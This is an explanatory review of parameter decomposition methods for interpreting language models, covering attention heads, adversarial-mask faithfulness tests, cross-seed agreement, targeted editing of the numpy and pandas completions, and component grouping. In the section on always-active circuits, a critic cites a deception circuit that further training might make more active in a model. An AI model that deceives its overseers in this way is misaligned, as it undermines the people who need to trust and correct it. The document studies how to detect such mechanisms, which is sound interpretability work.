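The number of subcomponents matters less. Bushnaq and colleagues tried between half and four times their main number, and each run ended with 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents that were active at least once per million tokens. They advise starting with more than needed and counting how many remain in use.

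### Attention behaviours spread over several heads

A transformer's attention layers contain several heads, which compute separate attention patterns in parallel. Researchers have usually studied heads one at a time, although a single behaviour can be spread over several of them. Parameter decomposition doesn't have to treat each head separately. The query matrices of all six heads in a layer form one large matrix, and a subcomponent of that matrix can write to any of the heads.

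This allows an exact breakdown of the attention scores, the numbers that a head converts into its attention pattern. Leaving out a constant scale factor, the score in head $h$ between a position $t$ and an earlier position $t'$ is

$$\sum_{c,c'} \big(V_{Q,c}\cdot a_t\big)\,\big(U^{h}_{Q,c}\big)^{\!\top} R_{\tau}\, U^{h}_{K,c'}\,\big(V_{K,c'}\cdot a_{t'}\big),$$

where $c$ runs over query subcomponents, $c'$ runs over key subcomponents, and $R_\tau$ is a rotation that encodes the distance $\tau$ between the positions. (For an exact sum, the $\Delta$-components count as further terms.) Each pair of subcomponents contributes one term per head, and researchers can remove a pair to see what changes.

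Bushnaq and colleagues used this to study attention to the previous token, a common behaviour in language models. In layer 1 of their model, one head places about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several others attend to it less strongly. They traced the behaviour to one query subcomponent, important on 96.7% of tokens, and one key subcomponent, important on 99.8%. The two interact strongly in several heads at short distances, and weakly or negatively at longer ones.

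Most subcomponents have some weight in every head, which Bushnaq and colleagues consider only weak evidence of shared computation. The ablations are more convincing. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect on average attention. Removing only this pair's contribution to the scores also destroyed the attention to recent tokens. The heads seem to carry forward mostly different information from those tokens, but the measurements are weak evidence for this.

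By contrast, another query subcomponent works almost entirely through two heads. It is important mainly on linking verbs such as "is" and "seems" when they follow "it" or "there". The detailed attention studies all concern layer 1, which uses far fewer subcomponents than any other layer, so the other layers may be harder to interpret.

The query subcomponent that drives previous-token attention also pairs with a key subcomponent that is important on punctuation, line breaks and some common words. Together they direct attention to recent boundaries in the text. The query subcomponent is nearly always active and takes part in both behaviours, which is relevant to an objection to the whole approach.

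### Circuits that are always active

A critic pointed out that parameter decomposition relies on each part mattering at only a few positions, while the circuits most worth understanding may be useful at many. The critic's example was a circuit for deception, which might rarely be active on ordinary text but be much more active in a model that further training had made deceptive. One of VPD's authors replied that the method can find parts that matter almost everywhere, such as the previous-token pair, but conceded that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if all of them were used at every position. Circuits used less often should be separable in theory, unless they are always used together, but the author did not know how well this would work in practice for circuits that are still used very often.

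The more often two circuits are used, the less the minimality penalty favors separating them. Suppose a matrix contains two rank-one circuits. One decomposition keeps them apart, while another uses two mixtures of them that add up to the same matrix, so both mixtures are needed whenever either circuit is. If both circuits are always in use, the penalty is 2 per position for either decomposition, so it doesn't favor the true circuits. If each is used independently at 90% of positions, the penalty is 1.8 for the separate circuits and 1.98 for the mixtures, so separating them lowers it by 9%. At 1% of positions, the penalties are 0.02 and 0.0398, so separating them lowers it by about half. Noise in training could hide the small advantage of separating frequent circuits.

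The previous-token pair only partly answers the objection. It shows that VPD can isolate a behaviour that is almost always active, but not that it can separate several such behaviours in the same matrices.

VPD's subcomponents, like SPD's, still belong to single matrices, so the researchers had to connect the pair's query and key subcomponents through further analysis.

### Larger models

*Weights Read and Write Features*, from September 2026, decomposes all 72 matrices in GPT-2 small's layers, about 85 million parameters, into 442,368 rank-one components. This appears to be the largest decomposition of a whole language model so far. The paper also covers two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, but decomposes only one matrix in each.

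Unlike VPD, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD) learns sparse features from the model's activations and uses each feature to switch one rank-one component on or off. The active components must then reproduce the output of the matrix itself, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through all the later layers. ASPD also doesn't require the components to sum to the original weights or to survive arbitrary ablations.

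*Weights Read and Write Features* also compares the two methods on one matrix from each of the three models. A language model had to pick the odd one out of five text examples, four on which a component was active and one taken from another component. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| Model | ASPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% |

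VPD scored near chance on the two larger models, even when the comparison ignored its weak activations, which had greatly improved its scores in tests by its developers. Adding ASPD's local training signal to VPD raised its scores only to 25% and 24%. These results suggest that VPD may scale poorly, but they aren't decisive, because the developers of a rival method ran the comparison and VPD needs careful tuning for each new model. The test also measures only whether a component is active on similar pieces of text, so a component can pass without being one of the model's mechanisms. VPD uses an ablation requirement to tell the difference, which ASPD has dropped.

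## Checking and grouping the pieces when the true mechanisms are unknown

A language model comes with no answer key. The obvious substitute is to check that the active parts reproduce the model's output, but a worthless decomposition can pass that check. Bushnaq and colleagues give an example. For each of the $X$ inputs in a training set, invent a part $\theta_x$ that makes the network produce the right output on $x$. Give that part causal importance 1 on its own input and 0 on every other. Then add one last part, never important, to make everything sum to the original weights $\theta$:

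$$\theta_{X+1} = \theta - \sum_{x=1}^{X}\theta_x .$$

This decomposition is a lookup table of the training data. It has perfect output on every training input, uses one part at a time and sums exactly to the weights, but someone could build it without looking inside the network, and it would fail on new inputs.

Mechanistic faithfulness requires the output to stay the same under any combination of ablations of unimportant parts, which rules out the lookup table. On one input, the part belonging to another input counts as unimportant, so switching it on should change nothing, but in the lookup table it adds unrelated weights and ruins the output. The same requirement lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of parts explains the output on $x_1$ and another explains it on $x_2$, the two sets together must give the right output on both.

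### Random masks and worst-case masks

SPD checks this requirement with random masks, which can miss serious faults. Suppose a model has 1,000 unused subcomponents on some input. Half of them push an output value up by 0.01 and half push it down by 0.01, so at full strength they cancel. A random mask multiplies each one by a number between 0 and 1, which typically shifts the output by

$$0.01 \times \sqrt{1000/12} \approx 0.09 .$$

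Keeping the 500 that push up and removing the 500 that push down shifts it by $500 \times 0.01 = 5$, more than fifty times as much. Random sampling would almost never produce that combination.

VPD therefore searches for harmful masks, meaning ones that make the output worse. It does this by adjusting the random numbers $r$ in SPD's mask formula with gradient ascent, keeping them between 0 and 1. The search can only change the masks of subcomponents that the decomposition has marked as at least partly unimportant. Starting a new search at every training step would take too much compute, so VPD carries its values of $r$ over from batch to batch and updates them three times per step. In principle, training could leave this search stuck where it no longer finds harmful masks, so Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate the decomposition with fresh searches that take more steps.

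The sum above also shows why requiring robustness to every mask is too strict. In superposition, inactive circuits add small amounts of noise that mostly cancel. Few people would call those 1,000 subcomponents important, yet the worst mask turns their noise into a shift of 5, so a decomposition that had to be robust to every such mask would have to mark many of them as important. To limit this problem, the evaluation applies the same $r$ to all the sequences in a batch. Noise varies between inputs, so a mask tuned to one input's noise has little effect on the others, whereas a systematic fault does damage on many inputs at once.

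Bushnaq and colleagues suggest choosing the level of robustness based on what researchers want to do with the decomposition. For example, someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the subcomponents that matter for biology. That set is very unlikely to match the noise on unrelated text, so a weakness that only a finely tuned mask can exploit may not matter. They admit that this answer isn't fully satisfying, and they don't know how much robustness is needed before explanations of single inputs can be combined.

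### How well the language model's decomposition holds up

The results for VPD's four-layer language model are mixed even before any search for harmful masks. The table gives the model's prediction loss with the $\Delta$-components left out. The last column shows how much of its training compute the original model had used when it first reached the same loss.

| Version of the model | Loss | Training compute |
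|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above zero | 2.94 | 11.8% |

Late in training, small improvements in loss take a lot of compute. The gap between a loss of 2.94 and one of 2.71 is larger than it looks, because the original model had reached 2.94 after about an eighth of its training.

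The output gets much worse when an adversarial search chooses the masks. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the divergence between the original and masked models' predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. A divergence of 0.83 means that the masked model typically gives a token less than half the probability the original gives it ($e^{0.83} \approx 2.3$). At 40.2, the predictions have nothing in common. The search had to use the same masks on 128 sequences, so noise peculiar to single inputs is unlikely to explain all of the damage. The researchers don't want complete robustness, but they think a much better result is achievable.

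A smaller experiment shows how misleading the weaker tests can be. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". Bushnaq and colleagues kept the trained subcomponents fixed and searched for the smallest set that would still predict "her", once with only the importances as masks and once with random and adversarial masks.

| Probability of "her" | 6 subcomponents | 150 subcomponents |
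|---|---|---|
| Importances used as masks | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random masks | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial masks | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents give a simple but incomplete explanation. Some carry the information that "princess" is female forward to "lost", and others respond to the verb by favouring a pronoun. They predict "her" more confidently than the full model does, but they leave out the subcomponents that suppress competing predictions, and four steps of adversarial search are enough to expose this. Selecting with random masks gave 14 subcomponents, which failed just as badly under adversarial attack. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much of the wider research on finding small circuits inside networks has the same fault, since most of it doesn't use adversarial tests. Their own larger set also falls short, as its drop to 0.443 shows.

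### Repeated runs and larger dictionaries

Another check is to decompose the same model again from a different random seed. For each subcomponent in one run, Bushnaq and colleagues found the most similar one in another run and averaged the cosine similarities. The average was 0.48 for write vectors and 0.52 for read vectors, compared with 0.13 for untrained decompositions. Transcoders, which are trained to reproduce a layer's activations using sparse features, scored 0.81. When trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, transcoders scored only 0.44, so the training target may account for much of the gap.

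Some disagreement between seeds is harmless. Two runs can divide a mechanism of rank two or more into different subcomponents, but only the sum of those subcomponents matters. Grouping the subcomponents should remove that kind of disagreement, but it raised similarity across seeds only from 0.28 for whole rank-one matrices to 0.32 for grouped components.

Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has a single true decomposition. Networks can solve the same problem in many ways, and there may likewise be many equally faithful ways to decompose a network. The researchers therefore care more about faithfulness than about agreement between seeds. That is reasonable, but seed agreement is one of the few checks that doesn't rely on VPD's own losses, and low agreement could also mean that the runs missed real structure.

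VPD does better on splitting, the tendency of a larger dictionary to break one feature into several narrower ones. The number of subcomponents in use stayed almost constant as the number available grew, as described earlier. Bushnaq and colleagues also found that 2.7% of the items in a small VPD dictionary had more than one close match (cosine above 0.5) in a dictionary eight times larger, compared with 57.0% for transcoders. VPD's figure is low partly because its runs agree poorly, which leaves some subcomponents with no close match at all. The nearly constant number of subcomponents in use is better evidence that VPD avoids splitting.

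### Editing the model

If the subcomponents are real parts of the model's computation, changing one should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its write vector with the direction that makes the model predict "o", so that emoticons would become surprised faces. The edit worked but had some side effects on other text.

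The authors compared the manual edit with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that learns a low-rank change to a matrix. Trained on ten examples, LoRA had smaller side effects than the manual edit on nearby text but larger ones on text in general. Trained on 947 examples, it beat the manual edit on both. The authors call their example cherry-picked, since they chose emoticons because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with them. An early experiment described on LessWrong, *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, fine-tuned a single number, the strength of one German-related subcomponent. This destroyed a 67-million-parameter model's ability to predict German.

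VPD did worse in an outside test in *Weights Read and Write Features*, which removed the components that most affected a chosen feature and measured how far the change was confined to that feature. On single matrices from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, VPD's edits were 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 times as well confined as removing the same number of components at random. The paper's own method, ASPD, scored 3.1, 2.7 and 6.7. VPD's faithfulness and ablation losses had mixed effects on its scores. The test somewhat favours ASPD because it measures features at the output of the decomposed matrix, which ASPD learns to reproduce. Even so, a method meant to isolate mechanisms should do better than random removal.

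### Decomposing only what matters for a task

Vigouroux and Sharkey's targeted parameter decomposition, published in July 2026, gave cleaner edits by recovering only the mechanisms used on a chosen set of inputs. The GPT-2 run in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* had already used only two sentences about athletes. But the activations on so little text cover only a few directions, which leaves the subcomponents unconstrained in all the others. Removing a subcomponent can therefore make the model worse on unrelated text.

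The targeted method fixes this with a second stream of ordinary text and a catch-all part. Each weight matrix becomes

$$W' = \sum_{c} m_c\, U_c V_c^\top + m_\Delta \Big(W - \sum_{c} U_c V_c^\top\Big),$$

where the bracket holds everything the subcomponents leave out. On the target inputs, an adversarial search may ablate the catch-all part, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the output without it. On ordinary text, the catch-all part is always fully on. The penalty on active subcomponents applies to both streams but never to the catch-all part. Mechanisms that the target inputs don't use therefore end up in the catch-all part, and the remaining subcomponents learn to interfere with ordinary text as little as possible.

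Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted three features in the 100-feature compressed computation model and recovered exactly three mechanisms in the input matrix. Training took about 500 steps, compared with 2,500 for the full decomposition. They then targeted CSS, the code that styles web pages, in VPD's language model. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents instead of 9,972. A model made only of these subcomponents stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6. On every other language they tried, the divergence was 2 or more, and on English the model tended to repeat "the".

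The most striking edits were in a 12-block model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. The model completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd", the usual short names for these Python libraries. Vigouroux and Sharkey found 248 subcomponents for these two prompts, some specific to one of them. Ablating the subcomponents specific to one prompt erased its completion and left the model's behaviour on other text almost unchanged. Without the second stream and the catch-all part, the subcomponents reproduced both completions just as well, but removing them badly damaged the model's behaviour on other text.

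They also rewired the model in two places, each time swapping the write vectors of a subcomponent specific to numpy and one specific to pandas, and rescaling the vectors to suit their new inputs. The edited models completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in ordinary code, and changed little on most other text. This is stronger evidence than a successful ablation, because training never optimises subcomponents to work after a swap. They tried only these two swaps, and both worked. They acknowledge that short memorised phrases are easy to edit and that general knowledge will probably be harder.

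Narrow target data can also make the decomposition coarser, because two mechanisms that are always active together on the target inputs can merge into one subcomponent. In VPD's model, the numpy and pandas prompts needed only 77 subcomponents under targeted decomposition, but they activate 1,708 in the full decomposition.

Redundancy is a more serious problem, and it affects full decompositions too. If a model has two mechanisms that can each produce an answer on their own, the minimality loss favours marking one of them as unimportant. The ablation test won't reveal this, because the output stays the same with or without the second mechanism as long as the first stays on. Someone who removed the first mechanism to erase a fact would find that the model could still produce it.

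Vigouroux and Sharkey trained two attention layers in a toy model to copy the same number, so that either could do it alone. The decomposition missed many of the redundant subcomponents. To look for hidden backups in the language models, they removed each subcomponent once from the full model and once from the circuit of active subcomponents. If the removal has little effect on the full model but clearly harms the circuit, something outside the circuit is probably compensating in the full model. They found no signs of this in the numpy and pandas decomposition but some in the CSS one. The test works for only a small fraction of subcomponents, so it can't rule out backups elsewhere.

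### Grouping subcomponents into components

SPD left the grouping of subcomponents into whole mechanisms unsolved. For VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues wrote an algorithm that looks for the grouping with the shortest description of which components the model uses. The cost of a grouping into $k$ components is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,\big(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i\big).$$

Here $s_i$ is the number of positions at which component $i$ is active (at least one of its subcomponents has an importance above 0.01), and $r_i$ is the number of subcomponents in it. Each use of a component adds $\log_2 k$ bits to identify it among the $k$ components, plus $\alpha$ for every rank-one matrix a reader must then examine. Larger components reduce the first term but increase the second.

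The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group. At each step, it calculates how each possible merger would change the value of the objective it minimizes, ranks the mergers, and picks one at random, strongly favoring those with the lowest resulting values. The randomness helps it avoid being stuck with a poor early choice. It continues until one group is left, then returns to the grouping after which mergers stopped lowering the objective's value.

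Two subcomponents show what $\alpha$ does. Suppose each is active at $s$ positions, and when one is active the other is too with probability $c$. Kept apart, they cost $2s(\log_2 k + \alpha)$. Merged, they are active at $s(2-c)$ positions and cost $\log_2 k + 2\alpha$ each time. If $k$ is large enough for one group fewer to make no difference, merging is cheaper when

$$\alpha < \frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}.$$

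With 10,000 groups, $\log_2 k$ is about 13.3. Subcomponents that are active together 90% of the time then merge if $\alpha$ is below about 60, while those active together 50% of the time merge only if $\alpha$ is below about 6.6. An $\alpha$ of 10 would therefore merge the first pair but not the second. The right value depends on how large a component people can still understand, and Bushnaq and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ only a little. They rarely used the groups in their analysis because single subcomponents were usually interpretable already.

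Mayner tested whether subcomponents should be grouped by how often they are active together, in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*. In 20 decompositions of toy networks with one to three layers, this method recovered the known mechanisms almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Counting a subcomponent as active above an importance of 0.01, as VPD does by default, lowered the score to 0.76, while a threshold of 0.1 gave 0.98. VPD's default may therefore be too low. Using gradients to group subcomponents by their effects on the output scored no better than chance.

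These scores come from an easier problem than VPD's, because Mayner supplied the correct number of groups, which $\alpha$ would otherwise determine. The result also depends on the importances being informative about the groups. In 27 artificial decompositions where they were not, co-activation scored at chance and the gradient method scored 0.36. On VPD's language model, which has no known grouping, co-activation was better at finding groups that preserve the model's predictions than the gradient-based alternatives were.

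The algorithm counts subcomponents as active together only if they are active at the same position. In an induction head, the query acts at the repeated token and the key acts at an earlier one, so the two may never be important at the same position, even though neither is useful without the other. The algorithm is therefore most likely to fail to group the subcomponents of circuits that move information between positions.

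Grouping after training also makes the ablation test stricter than necessary. Suppose two subcomponents of one mechanism add $+1$ and $-1$ to an output. Their contributions cancel, so scaling the whole mechanism up or down doesn't change the output. But VPD hasn't yet grouped the two during training, so it can remove one and keep the other. This shifts the output by 1, so VPD has to mark both as important. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how often this happens in practice. If it proves to be a problem, they suggest forming the groups during training, so that the search for harmful masks can treat each group as a unit.
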